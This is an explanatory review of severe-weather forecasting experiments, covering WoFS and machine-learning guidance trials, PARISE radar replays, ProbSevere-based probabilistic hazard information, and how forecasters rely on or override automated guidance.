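The consensus outlooks were better calibrated, largely because of the averaging. If four people each give a different area a 40 percent chance of hail and everywhere else zero, their average is 10 percent in each of the four areas. Averaging keeps the total probability on the map the same but leaves high values only where most people agree. This reduces overconfidence, but it also blurs the outlook of anyone who correctly located the threat. The experts generally scored better than the consensus on measures other than calibration.

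In 2022 the hail and wind outlooks were close to calibrated, although the higher wind probabilities were too low. The difference from 2021 may come from the weather rather than from more cautious forecasters. The 2022 trial had 815 wind reports in its two forecast hours, compared with 148 in three hours in 2021. Forecasters with the same habits can look overconfident in a quiet spring and underconfident in a busy one, so a single season is not enough for a service to judge its forecasters' calibration.

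### The "practically perfect" map

To help raters judge the outlooks, the organisers made a "practically perfect" map for each hazard and hour, meant to resemble the outlook a forecaster could have drawn if they had known where the reports would occur. A computer spreads each report over the surrounding area with a bell-shaped curve and combines the results into probabilities. The width of the curve determines how precise the map looks.

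In 2021 the organisers used a width of 40 km, at which a single report produced a peak of about 34 percent. Participants often said the resulting areas were too small for any forecaster to match. After the experiment, Gallo and colleagues varied the width and checked which maps most resembled the experts' outlooks. They recommended 70 km for one-hour outlooks.

This makes the reference map more realistic, but it assumes that the experts drew areas of the right size. The best width was also usually 10 to 20 km smaller for experts with WoFS than for those without, so the choice of width can favour one group. A narrower curve favours small, confident areas over broad ones. The organisers reduced this risk in 2021 by telling raters to give more weight to the reports themselves.

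### Procedure of the 2022 trial

National Weather Service forecasters applied to take part, and regional science chiefs selected them. Most participants attended for one week. Each afternoon the organisers ran a control group and a group with the machine-learning product, each with two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants. They assigned people to groups at random. Participants changed groups within the week, for example by spending Monday to Wednesday in the control group and Thursday and Friday in the other.

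The groups met in separate, facilitated video calls and did not communicate with each other. At the start of each session with the product, the facilitators explained how it and WoFS worked. They told both groups that a one-hour outlook should have smaller areas and higher probabilities than the Storm Prediction Center's day-long outlooks.

From 2:15 to 3:15 pm, participants drew initial outlooks for tornadoes, hail and wind in each of the two forecast hours. They then updated these outlooks using newer WoFS forecasts. Before leaving, they answered questions about their confidence and how many WoFS products they had viewed. Those who had the machine-learning product also rated its usefulness.

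The next morning, participants rated the outlooks on the same five-step scale as in 2021, comparing them with storm reports, hail sizes estimated from radar, official warnings and the practically perfect map. They had 72 outlooks to rate for each day. These covered three hazards, two forecast hours, and an initial and an updated version, with six maps for each combination. Each group supplied three of the six maps, two from experts and one consensus. Flora and colleagues later scored the updated outlooks against quality-controlled storm reports.

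### Results by hazard

The table compares experts who had the machine-learning product with experts who had only WoFS.

| | Hail | Wind | Tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve with the product | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Change in that area | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Change in the precision-recall area | 20–25% higher | 20–25% higher | More than 50% higher |
| Brier skill score | Higher | Higher | Higher |
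| Mean next-day rating | Higher, significant | Higher, significant, largest gain | Higher, significant |

The precision-recall area comes from plotting the success ratio (precision) against the probability of detection (recall) at every threshold. Like the critical success index, it leaves out correct negatives, which makes it more informative than the ROC area for rare events. The tornado gain looks the most impressive partly because it starts from a low base. For example, a hypothetical rise from 0.10 to 0.16 would be a 60 percent gain but still leave a poor forecast.

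The product helped experts in different ways on different days. On 3 May it highlighted north-west Ohio, where the WoFS maps had shown only a weak signal for wind. The experts with the product drew areas almost ten times as large as those of the control group, which badly underestimated the event. On 26 May the control group's wind areas were six times as large as those of the experts with the product, one of whom drew a small area that matched the reports well. Flora and colleagues also found that when experts with the product did badly, so did the control group. This is some evidence that the product did not lead forecasters into errors they would otherwise have avoided, but it comes from a review of cases, not a planned test of over-reliance.

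The results were weaker for the other participants, whose consensus received higher average ratings with the product than without it, but none of the differences was significant. The product may still have helped them. Each group had two expert outlooks but only one consensus, so there were fewer ratings from which to detect a difference.

Scored against reports, the consensus outlooks made with the product matched or beat the experts' outlooks made without it for every hazard. This does not mean that the product made researchers as good as professional forecasters, because the consensus averaged several people's outlooks while each expert worked alone, and the experts might have done better with more experience of WoFS.

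Gallo and colleagues noted that the preliminary rating gain from the product in 2022 was about as large as the gain from WoFS in 2021. Raters saw both groups' maps together and may have judged them partly against each other, so a rating of "above average" could represent a different level of skill in each year. The similar gains therefore do not show that the two tools are equally valuable.

### Confidence and workload

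Participants with the product made better outlooks but were not significantly more confident in them. Many wrote that they felt encouraged to issue higher probabilities when the product matched their own expectations, and less confident when it did not. These effects may have partly cancelled out. Participants also had little time to learn when to trust the product, since they used it for two or three days at most.

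Participants who had the new guidance reported viewing significantly more WoFS products than the control group, although the developers had expected it to save work by condensing many WoFS maps into a few. The control group most often reported viewing 6 to 10 products, while the group with the guidance more often reported 11 to 15. When the guidance highlighted an unexpected area, participants may have opened other maps to find out why.

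The outlooks may therefore have been better because the machine-learning probabilities helped directly, or because they prompted people to examine the weather more thoroughly. A service that installed the product would get either benefit only if its forecasters had time to look at the extra maps alongside their other work. The counts are rough because participants estimated them from memory and may have counted versions of the same map separately. In 2019 the organisers tracked the forecasters' product use, as Gallo, Wilson and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Forecast Evolution Using the Warn-on-Forecast System*.

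Most participants called the explanation graphics at least somewhat useful, but many barely used them. Some said the graphics helped them understand what the model was responding to, while others said they added to an already crowded screen. The graphics showed the same five inputs for every storm, but participants most often said they preferred inputs chosen for the particular storm. Because everyone who had the probabilities also had the graphics, the trial cannot show whether the explanations improved the outlooks.

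### Leakage into the control group

Both 2022 groups used the same web page, and the organisers had no time to block the control group's access to the machine-learning product. They trusted the control group not to use it and reminded them frequently. The 2021 arrangement was safer because the control group's viewer did not include WoFS.

Leakage of this kind usually makes a useful tool look less useful. Suppose the product raises an outlook's rating by 0.4 points, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and benefits fully. The control group's average then rises by 0.1, and the measured difference falls to 0.3. Moving forecasters between groups within the week could have a similar effect, since a forecaster who used the product on Monday might remember on Thursday which WoFS maps had mattered.

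Participants knew which group they were in, so people in the control group may have made less effort because they lacked the new tool, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. The published results show no sign of this, but they don't rule it out. A log of opened pages would have shown whether the control group used the product.

### Who rated the outlooks

The raters could probably tell which group had drawn each outlook. In the published examples from both years, each group's three maps are in a separate row. The 2021 organisers called the experts "WOF" or "NOWOF" by group. The 2022 results describe several model comparisons as blinded, but not these outlooks, and no account of either trial mentions hiding the groups. Even without labels, raters who had drawn some of the maps the previous afternoon could have recognised them.

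Knowing which group made a forecast could have influenced the raters, especially as the experiment attracts people who are keen on new tools. But if they had simply favoured the new tool, they should also have preferred the consensus outlooks made with it, and in 2021 they rated the two consensus outlooks about equally. In 2022, the experts with the product also scored better against storm reports for every hazard, and those scores do not depend on anyone's opinion.

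Some people rated their own outlooks, although Flora and colleagues say that most ratings came from others. Self-rating would bias the comparison only if one group rated itself more generously than the other did. Self-ratings are not always generous. In another 2022 activity, the National Weather Service forecasters rated their own updated outlooks lower than the other participants rated theirs.

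Storm reports have weaknesses too, particularly for wind. According to the 2022 operations plan by Clark and colleagues, roughly 90 percent of thunderstorm wind reports contain no measured speed. Many give an estimate of exactly 50 knots, the threshold for severe wind, often because a tree has fallen. Winds below 50 knots probably caused some of this damage.

The developers trained the product on storm reports, and the trial scored the outlooks against the same kind of reports. The product may therefore have learned where people report wind damage as well as where severe wind occurs. Flora and colleagues acknowledge that a better match with reports may not mean better forecasts of truly severe wind. This concern matters most for the wind ratings, which showed the largest gain. Scoring the outlooks against measured gusts would be a fairer test, though many storms never pass over an instrument.

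### How many independent cases there were

The significance tests compared average ratings using Welch's t-test, which treats every rating as independent. But many of the ratings concern the same day's weather, as in the blind ratings of AI models. The test therefore underestimates how much the result might change in another spring, and the published p-values are too low.

The same problem affects the number of participants. Flora and colleagues report 260, but Clark and colleagues count just over 165 participants and 260 survey responses over 21 days. The 260 is probably the number of responses, many of them from people who answered on several days.

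A sample-size formula for grouped data can correct for this, but a simpler check is to count days. The 2022 experiment had 19 mornings of ratings. If the product made no difference, each group's experts would be equally likely to receive the higher average rating each morning. For the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the group with the product would need the higher average on at least 15 of the 19 mornings. Neither the testbed's report nor the paper says on how many mornings it did. Even this check would slightly overstate the evidence, because storms on consecutive days often belong to the same weather system and the same forecasters stay for a whole week.

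The tornado results are based on the least evidence. The 2022 forecast hours contained 70 tornado reports, and only four days stood out for multiple tornadoes. In 2021 there were just 36 reports. Tornado outlooks still received the highest ratings of any hazard that year, probably because raters rewarded low probabilities on days without tornadoes. Those ratings are weak evidence of whether WoFS helps when a tornado is coming.

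The results are also limited because the participants volunteered to try new guidance and may have used it more readily than other forecasters would. Their enthusiasm does not explain the difference between the groups, since random assignment should have spread keen forecasters evenly. The task was unusual too, because neither local offices nor the Storm Prediction Center issue one-hour probability outlooks.

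### What the product could do alone

Neither trial tested the AI alone, although Flora and colleagues could have converted the product's storm probabilities into an outlook automatically and scored it alongside the human ones. The 2022 trial therefore measures uplift but not complementarity.

The comparison also provides little evidence about how much forecasters relied on the product. Most participants who described their workflow said they used it at the start and end of their work, often to adjust the position or probability of a contour. But they had access to it from the beginning, so their first outlooks don't show what they would have drawn without it. The organisers already collected two versions of every outlook. If they had withheld the product until the update, they could have measured how far each forecaster moved towards it, although newer WoFS forecasts would have caused some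 of the changes.

The developers treated the 2022 results as a reason to improve the product and its training materials. Participants had complained that the storm tracks were too large, so the developers planned to add a smaller area of focus within each track. They also planned to predict the severity of hazards. To make the model rely less on storm reports, they proposed training it on radar estimates or official warnings.

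## Replayed storms: testing forecasters on past events

The trials of 2021 and 2022 depended on whatever weather arrived, and few of their days brought tornadoes. In a replay, organisers show a past event at its original pace, so that participants decide without knowing the outcome. Between 2010 and 2015, the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) used replays in the Phased Array Radar Innovative Sensing Experiment (PARISE), which tested whether faster radar updates improve warnings. In the largest round, forecasters with the fastest updates detected more tornadoes, and a smaller share of their tornado warnings were false, but most of the gain in detection came from a single storm. Although PARISE tested a source of data, the same methods would work for an AI system.

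### The first three rounds

US forecasters' radars take four to six minutes to scan the surrounding storms at every height. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and can update a 90-degree sector about once a minute. It may replace the present network, so the National Weather Service needed to know whether forecasters could use the extra data.

Each of the first three rounds had 12 forecasters. In 2010 the forecasters worked in pairs on one replayed storm. Heinselman, LaDue and Lazrus found in *Exploring Impacts of Rapid-Scan Radar Data on NWS Warning Decisions* that pairs with radar updates every 43 seconds had longer tornado lead times (the interval between a warning and the event) than pairs with updates every four and a half minutes. The pairs with faster updates also had a higher false alarm ratio.

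In the 2012 experiment, every forecaster received radar updates each minute. *Tornado Warning Decisions Using Phased Array Radar Data* (Heinselman, LaDue and colleagues, 2014) reports a median tornado lead time of 20 minutes. *Forecaster Performance and Workload* (Wilson, Heinselman and colleagues) reports a lead time of 7 minutes for weak tornadoes at the forecasters' own offices. But the offices had faced different storms, and nobody in the experiment worked the same storms with slower updates. The longer lead time could be due to the radar, the choice of storms, or forecasters concentrating better because they had nothing else to do.

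The 2013 round added a control group. Bowden, Heinselman and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Phased Array Radar Data on Forecaster Performance*, gave half the forecasters one-minute radar updates and the control group five-minute updates for two hail and wind events. Both groups saw data from the same radar, with scans removed for the control group, so the comparison isolated the effect of update speed from other differences between the old and new radars. The median lead time was 21.5 minutes with one-minute updates and 17.3 minutes with five-minute updates, a statistically significant difference.

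### Design of the 2015 round

The final round ran for six weeks in August and September 2015. NSSL's *PARISE 2015* lists three parts: a main experiment, an eye-tracking experiment and a focus group. The 30 forecasters came from 25 offices in ten Great Plains states and had between 1 and 27 years of experience.

For the main experiment, Wilson and colleagues chose nine cases from the radar's archive of central Oklahoma storms. Three had tornadoes, three had severe hail or wind, and three were "null", although one of these produced severe hail and was null only for tornadoes. The researchers wanted a variety of storm types, hazards and distances from the radar. They also needed unbroken data and enough time for forecasters to reach a decision. The cases lasted from about half an hour to just over an hour.

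The researchers assigned the forecasters at random to three groups of ten. A forecaster's group determined whether updates came about every one, two or five minutes in a given case, and the speeds rotated so that everyone used each speed once for each type of event. For the three tornado cases, such a rotation could look like this:

| | First tornado case | Second tornado case | Third tornado case |
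|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Group B | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Group C | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

Every storm therefore had ten forecasters at each speed, and an unusually strong group could not favour the same speed throughout.

Participants worked alone and took the cases in random order. Before each case, they watched a video briefing on the weather leading up to it. They then examined the radar data as it arrived, received storm reports, and issued warnings when they thought it necessary. They did not discuss the storms until the end of the week.

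### Lead time, detection and false alarms

| | 1-minute updates | 2-minute updates | 5-minute updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead time, all warnings (minutes) | 17 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| Median lead time, tornadoes (minutes) | 12.7 | 8 | 9 |
| Probability of detection, all hazards | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| False alarm ratio, all warnings | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Probability of detection, tornadoes | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
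| False alarm ratio, tornado warnings | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The overall differences in lead time were not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Wilson and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only the first report in each case and leaving out two cases in which speed had made little difference. The medians became 14.5, 10.5 and 5.5 minutes, and the differences were significant. Looking at first reports makes sense because the first event of the day is usually the hardest to warn for. But leaving out cases because they showed little effect makes an effect easier to find, so the result for all nine cases is safer to rely on.

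The tornado detection scores depend on only five tornadoes from three storms. One supercell, a long-lived rotating storm, produced three of them, and forecasters at every update speed detected all three. Almost every forecaster missed a tornado in a squall line that lasted one minute. The groups differed mainly on the remaining tornado, a weak one from a cluster of supercells. Eight of the ten forecasters with one-minute updates warned for it in time, compared with six with two-minute updates and one with five-minute updates. It accounts for 0.14 of the 0.16 difference in detection scores between the fastest and slowest updates.

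The gap between eight out of ten and one out of ten is too large to be explained by which forecasters happened to be in each group, so the faster updates almost certainly helped with that storm. It is much less certain how often they would help with other storms, and only a trial with more storms could show that.

Faster updates also helped forecasters avoid false alarms. In the supercell case that produced no tornado, five of the ten forecasters with five-minute updates issued tornado warnings, compared with four with two-minute updates and one with one-minute updates.

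### Mental workload

After each case, participants watched a recording of their screen and rated their mental effort at five-minute intervals, from 1 ("underutilized") to 5 ("excessive", meaning they left tasks unfinished and did not feel in control). The median rating was 2 or 3 for every case and update speed, but forecasters with one-minute updates gave about twice as many ratings of 4 or 5 as those with slower updates. They also gave 16 of the 26 ratings of 5.

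Participants also explained their ratings. Some who received one-minute updates said they could not examine one scan properly before the next arrived. Among those who received five-minute updates, most ratings of 5 came from trouble with the software, and three others came from one forecaster who needed a bathroom break. Without the explanations, the researchers could have attributed all of these ratings to the radar.

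Having forecasters rate their effort afterwards avoids interrupting them when they are busiest, but they then rely on memory and know how the case turned out. The task was also simpler than real warning duty, so the moderate average rating is not evidence that a busy office could handle one-minute data.

### Why the warnings differed

In 2010 the researchers mainly watched the forecasters and had to guess at their reasoning. From 2012 they used a structured interview. Bowden and Heinselman describe it in *A Qualitative Analysis of NWS Forecasters' Use of Phased-Array Radar Data* as three passes through the case. First, the forecaster watches the screen recording and recalls what they were seeing, thinking and doing, while a researcher types a timeline. The forecaster then corrects the timeline. Finally, the researcher asks why the forecaster made each warning decision, what information they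 used and how confident they were.

Two interviews from 2013 show how faster updates could prevent a false alarm. Both forecasters worked the same case, a storm that produced no tornado. In the first ten minutes, the forecaster with slow updates received two scans. The rotation had tightened and deepened between them, and she issued a tornado warning. The forecaster with fast updates received ten scans in that time. She drafted a warning when she saw the rotation approach the ground, but decided not to send it after watching the rotation weaken over the next few minutes.

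The researchers also counted what forecasters reported noticing, understanding and expecting. Those with one-minute updates reported noticing significantly more in both cases, which is unsurprising because they had about five times as many scans. The differences in understanding and expectation were not significant. One forecaster who reported relatively little did better than most of the others, so noticing more did not guarantee better warnings. Another found her reasoning so "automated" that she struggled to put it into words. Participants also knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves, which may have changed how they worked. The interviews are therefore more useful for exploring how the faster updates helped than for measuring how much they helped.

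### Where forecasters looked

Eye tracking records where forecasters look without relying on their memory. Wilson, Heinselman and Kang used it in *Comparing Forecaster Eye Movements during the Warning Decision Process*, in which the 30 forecasters from 2015 worked a separate one-hour replay of hail and wind storms. Half, again chosen at random, received one-minute updates and the rest received five-minute updates. A device below the screen sampled their gaze 300 times a second. The researchers discarded six poor recordings, which left 12 forecasters in each group.

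The researchers counted and timed fixations, the moments when the eye is nearly still, in each area of the display, and compared the paths that forecasters' eyes took across the screen. Update speed made little difference to the fixations. The paths varied significantly more within one group than the other at several stages, but the researchers used screen recordings and interviews to trace this to particular people. One forecaster clicked on icons where the others used the keyboard, and another was struggling with a warning outline that kept jumping around the screen. With eye tracking alone, the researchers could easily have attributed differences caused by personal habits and faulty software to the radar.

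The choice of storm may also have hidden a real effect. The expected threat did not change during the hour, so forecasters had little reason to shift their attention, however quickly their data updated. The recordings also showed only which type of data forecasters were looking at, not which scan, because they constantly moved between heights and times. Researchers studying AI guidance would face a similar limit, because a forecaster can look at a probability for a long time and then ignore it.

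### Sixteen forecasters and WoFS

*Collaborative Exploration of Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance for NWS Forecast Operations*, by Wilson, Burke and colleagues, reports on a virtual replay experiment held in winter 2021 to learn where WoFS would fit into the work of several offices. Sixteen National Weather Service forecasters took part over four weeks, with four each week: two from local offices, one from the Storm Prediction Center and one from the Weather Prediction Center, which handles heavy rain. They had assigned roles, worked the same storms together, and then joined three focus groups.

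The researchers chose two events from 2018 in which WoFS gave both useful and misleading signals. The first was a tornado outbreak in Iowa that was worse than forecasters had expected. The second was a long evening of storms over the northern Plains. Both events were outside the local forecasters' region, which made it less likely that anyone would remember them.

All the participants had the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), so the experiment could not measure how much it helped them. The timing of warnings would also have been a poor measure of their performance, because a supporting forecaster issued the warnings for them. The organisers made this change after a pilot showed that issuing warnings took too much of the participants' time.

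The researchers could follow how guidance moved between people, including decisions that a score for the warnings would not have measured. In one week, the local forecasters saw that the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) predicted strong rotation outside a draft watch area, and the Storm Prediction Center forecaster moved the boundary east. In another week, local forecasters used WoFS to draw a public graphic that extended the threat area 95 km and an hour beyond the tornado warning.

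Participants also drew flowcharts of their usual work beforehand and marked afterwards what WoFS would change. Four expected no change because they treated WoFS like the other storm-scale models they already used. Wilson and colleagues concluded that forecasters need training in what makes WoFS different. Alternatively, WoFS may add little for some experienced forecasters. The experiment had no control group, so its results could not distinguish between these explanations.

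In the focus groups, participants named many more uses for WoFS than problems. But all four groups raised concerns about trust, lack of time and data overload, and some local forecasters asked who in their office would be free to look at the guidance. A weather service can learn from these answers what to prepare for, but they are weaker evidence of the benefits, since all the participants had seen WoFS before and its own research team ran the discussions.

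### Replay and live weather

A replay gives every participant the same event, so differences between participants cannot come from the weather. The four WoFS groups worked the same storms, but members of the first group talked to each other the least and members of the fourth the most. If the weather had been live, a busier storm in the fourth week could have explained this difference.

Live trials also lose days of data. *Analysis of End User Access of Warn-on-Forecast Guidance Products*, a study of the 2019 WoFS outlooks by Wilson, Gallo and colleagues, could use only 13 days. It excluded another 11, partly for training and partly because WoFS was unavailable. A replay avoids such outages, but forecasters will face them at work, so organisers may want to simulate some.

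Organisers can also replay rare disasters, and run the same event again with new participants when the tool changes. They know in advance where the guidance was wrong, so they can deliberately test whether participants rely on it too much. In a live trial, they have to wait for the tool to fail on an important day.

Replay leaves out much of a forecaster's job. In the 2015 round of PARISE, forecasters had no colleagues to consult and only some of their usual radar products. They took no phone calls, and no member of the public was in danger. Participants in the WoFS experiment did have colleagues to consult, but they still appreciated the "minimal distraction", which forecasters in a local office don't have on a tornado day.

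Replays also leave out quiet days. A forecaster invited to Norman for a storm experiment expects storms, and may issue warnings more readily than at work. In one null case from 2015, 26 of the 30 forecasters issued severe thunderstorm warnings for storms that produced no severe reports. Expectation may not have been the cause, because the storms may have looked dangerous on radar or produced hail that nobody reported. Either way, an hour-long replay cannot show whether a forecaster would notice the first sign of trouble after a week of uneventful shifts.

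### How the choice of cases changes the false alarm ratio

Selecting dangerous events changes the scores even if forecasters behave as they do at work. Suppose a forecaster warns for 80 percent of the storms that produce a tornado and 20 percent of those that do not. The table applies these rates to two sets of 1,000 storms.

| | 50% of storms produce a tornado | 5% of storms produce a tornado |
|---|---|---|
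| Storms with a tornado | 500 | 50 |
| Hits | 400 | 40 |
| Misses | 100 | 10 |
| Storms without a tornado | 500 | 950 |
| False alarms | 100 | 190 |
| Probability of detection | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False alarm ratio | 100/500 = 0.20 | 190/230 = 0.83 |
| Critical success index | 400/600 = 0.67 | 40/240 = 0.17 |

The forecaster is equally skilful in both columns, but one warning in five is false in the first and more than four in five in the second. In general, if p is the share of storms that produce a tornado, H the probability of detection and F the false alarm rate (the share of harmless storms that receive a warning), then:

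False alarm ratio = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp]

The choice of cases can even change which of two tools scores higher. Suppose the forecaster above was using tool A. With tool B, the same forecaster warns less often, for 60 percent of tornadic storms and 4 percent of the others. When half the storms are tornadic, A has the higher critical success index, 0.67 against 0.58. When 5 percent are tornadic, B has the higher index, 0.34 against 0.17. In the first set, the forecaster catches 100 more tornadoes with A than with B but issues 80 more false alarms. In the second, the forecaster catches only 10 more with A and issues 152 more false alarms. A weather service that used the first set to choose between the tools could install the wrong one.

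Half of the 2012 PARISE cases were tornadic, so warning on every storm would give a false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that are false alarms) of about 0.5. All but one of the forecasters stayed below 0.5, which Wilson and colleagues describe as better than chance. That benchmark is fair for those cases, but if only 5 percent of the storms were tornadic, warning on every storm would give a ratio of 0.95. The 2015 comparison between update speeds is more reliable because all three speeds had the same cases, but an office should not expect the tornado false alarm ratio of 0.29 in daily work.

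Organisers can partly correct for selection by taking H and F from the replay and putting the real frequency of tornadoes into the formula. This assumes that the harmless storms in the replay are typical. A supercell without a tornado is much harder to dismiss than an ordinary thunderstorm, so a replay full of them will overstate F, and the corrected false alarm ratio will be too high. To estimate F for daily work, organisers would need to include a random sample of the storms that forecasters monitor.

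## When forecasters keep, change or override automated guidance

Between 2014 and 2017, the Hazardous Weather Testbed developed software that outlines a storm's threat area, projects it forward and gives it a probability. Forecasters could accept this first guess, edit parts of it or replace it, and the software logged what they did. In 2017 the edited threat areas were slightly more likely than the software's own to contain a storm report, but only because forecasters had added an extra margin around some storms. The logs can't be used to measure how much forecasters relied on the software, because nobody recorded what they would have drawn without it.

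### A moving threat area

A conventional US warning is a fixed polygon, so a town is either inside or outside it. Probabilistic hazard information would add a "plume", a band of probabilities that stretches along the storm's expected path and moves with the storm. To make one, a forecaster outlines the storm, sets its speed and direction, decides how long the threat will last, draws a curve of how the probability will change, and writes a short discussion.

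Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues (2014) report in *Findings from the 2014 Hazardous Weather Testbed Probabilistic Hazard Information Experiment* that the workload was manageable for the six forecasters who tried this, as long as each had no more than about four or five hazards to look after. Plumes are also meant for storms too weak to need a warning, so a busy day would easily exceed that limit.

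From 2015, the first guesses for severe thunderstorms came from ProbSevere, a NOAA statistical model that combines satellite, radar and weather-model data and updates each storm about every two minutes. *Forecaster Decision-Making with Automated Probabilistic Guidance in the 2015 Hazardous Weather Testbed* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016) reports that forecasters could allow or deny a single outline, override some of its elements, or use a slider to hide every first guess above or below a chosen probability. The slider let them dismiss many first guesses without opening any, and a count of edits to issued forecasts would miss those rejections.

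### Four levels of automation

*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) is the fullest account of the four years. It sorts forecasts into four levels according to what the forecaster controlled and what the automation controlled.

| Level | Storm outline | Other elements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | Forecaster | Forecaster |
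| 2. Forecaster geometry | Forecaster | At least one left to the software |
| 3. Automated geometry | Software | At least one changed by the forecaster |
| 4. Automated forecast | Software | Software |

Forecasters tended to leave weak storms entirely to the software and to take full control of the most dangerous ones. They also drew tornado threats by hand. In 2015 the software produced so many tornado outlines that forecasters deleted them and started again.

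In 2015 forecasters made about 60 percent of their forecasts manually. In 2016 they kept the automated outline for more than 80 percent of forecasts. In 2017 their choices were more evenly split, though they still used the automated outline most often.

Karstens and colleagues attribute the jump from 2015 to 2016 to the editing tools. ProbSevere itself had hardly changed, and the jump may not reflect a sudden growth in trust. The 2015 figure also includes tornado forecasts, for which forecasters used little automation. In 2016, the software still let forecasters reshape an outline that was under automated control, but it discarded their changes when they issued the forecast, so some of the outlines logged as accepted that year were ones that forecasters had tried to change. The developers removed the misleading controls in 2017.

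### Which elements forecasters changed

When forecasters shared control with the software, they changed the discussion text and the probability trend in more than 80 percent of forecasts. They changed the storm's speed or direction in 40 to 50 percent, and its outline in 10 to 20 percent. Their work on the text suited its readers, since all six emergency managers in the 2017 trial gave the discussion the highest possible score for importance, well above the probabilities.

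The low figure for outlines is weak evidence that the outlines were good, because a forecaster who redraws an outline has to keep redrawing it as the storm moves, whereas the software updates an accepted one automatically. Workload also affects acceptance. *Role of Automated Guidance when Forecasters Issuing Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)* (Ling, James and colleagues, 2017) found that busy forecasters in the 2016 trial concentrated on the most severe threats and left the rest to the software. They may have accepted the software's first guesses for those other threats without checking them.

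The probabilities give clearer evidence that forecasters use guidance more when it is better. In 2016 the first guess started at ProbSevere's current value and fell in a straight line to zero by the end of the plume, whatever the storm was doing. Forecasters used ProbSevere's value in only about 5 percent of cases. In 2017 a machine-learning model predicted how each storm's probability would change, and the share rose to about 30 percent. The new model may not explain the whole increase, because the storms and most of the forecasters differed between the two years and the developers had also redesigned the probability tool.

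### How the edited forecasts scored

The 2014 trial included a controlled comparison on two hail events, in which forecasters used the existing warning software in the control case and the new tool in the test case. *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues, 2015) reports that the probabilistic forecasts were more skilful than the conventional warnings. Automated probabilities were better calibrated than the forecasters' own and covered less area with false alarms, but did worse on the traditional verification scores. Because this second comparison is between software and people, it does not show that people forecast better when they use the software.

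*Correcting, Improving, and Verifying Automated Guidance in a New Warning Paradigm* (Harrison, 2018) came closer to measuring the value of the edits. In 2017, nine forecasters worked three archived cases, which had 41 storm reports in total, and issued 2,428 plumes. Harrison scored each plume three times: as issued, without any margin the forecaster had added around the storm, and without any of the forecaster's changes to the automated guidance.

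| Version of the plume | Share containing a storm report when it occurred |
|---|---|
| As issued | 75% |
| Without the added margin | 69% |
| With all edits removed | 70% |

The other edits, such as changes to the storm's motion, barely changed the share of plumes containing a report. The margin raised it, but a larger area is more likely to contain a report whoever draws it, and Harrison did not score the extra area warned unnecessarily. Adding a fixed margin to every outline might have worked as well. When Harrison added 2 km around every automated outline in a separate set of storms from spring 2015, the share rose from about 80 to 84 percent, and with 5 km it reached 89 percent.

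The edits did not help forecasters catch more storm reports. About 60 percent of reports fell inside a plume when they occurred, whichever version Harrison scored. A slightly larger share of the unedited plumes contained a report at lead times of 20 to 30 minutes, but the forecasters' versions had the larger share at lead times of more than 35 minutes.

The unedited version still depends on forecasters' choices of which storms to issue plumes for and how long each should last, so it does not show how the AI would perform alone. Choosing the storms is the forecasters' most important decision, since fewer than 1 percent of the automated outlines in the spring 2015 data belonged to a storm that produced a report.

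Harrison also found that the first-guess probabilities were better calibrated than the forecasters' probabilities, which differed from the first guesses by a median of about 3 percentage points. But Harrison judged accuracy against ProbSevere's own later probability for the same storm, which the first-guess model had been trained to predict, so the result mainly measures agreement with ProbSevere. The forecasters were instead entering their confidence that the storm would be severe. A forecaster who correctly expected a storm to stop producing hail while ProbSevere's probability stayed high would be counted as wrong.

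### Probabilities from WoFS in 2023

ProbSevere starts from existing storms, and the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) is weaker on newly formed storms because it depends on observations of them. WoFS-PHI, a newer machine-learning product, combines the two to give probabilities from 30 minutes to three hours ahead. *Forecasters' Use of Warn-on-Forecast System Probabilistic Hazard Information (WoFS-PHI)* (Heinselman, Loken and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2023 trial, which used four replayed cases each week.

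*The Experimental Warning Program 2022–2023 Experiment Summary* (Berry, Lyza and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nine forecasters from local offices and five from the Storm Prediction Center, held over three weeks. Each week, one of the three local forecasters analysed the storm environment, another issued warnings and the third handled communication. Together, the local and national forecasters issued products ranging from watches to plumes and warnings. They had both the new and traditional tools, and researchers used surveys and interviews to study how they used WoFS-PHI. This design can show where WoFS-PHI fits into the work of the two kinds of office, but it cannot measure how much WoFS-PHI improves that work.

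*Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at which forecasters typically acted across the testbed's experiments between 2021 and 2024.

| | Plume issued to inform partners | Warning issued |
|---|---|---|
| Severe thunderstorm | 20–50% | 40–75% |
| Tornado | 10–40% | 25–60% |

The ranges overlap, so forecasters did not apply one fixed cut-off to every storm. A storm with a 45 percent chance of severe weather might get a warning one time and only a plume another time.

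Calhoun and colleagues also note that forecasters now choose much more similar probabilities for the same storm than they did in early experiments without a first guess. This consistency helps an emergency manager who deals with several offices, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Two forecasters who would have chosen 30 and 70 percent on their own may both choose 55 because the software produced that number, and if the software is wrong, they will make the same mistake.

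### Measures of reliance

To measure reliance properly, a trial must record four things for each case: the person's judgement before seeing the advice, the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, first alone and then with a machine's answer on the screen, and changes an answer only when the machine disagrees.

| Before the advice | Cases | Correct after the advice |
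|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the machine right | 20 | 14 |
| Only the human right | 10 | 6 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

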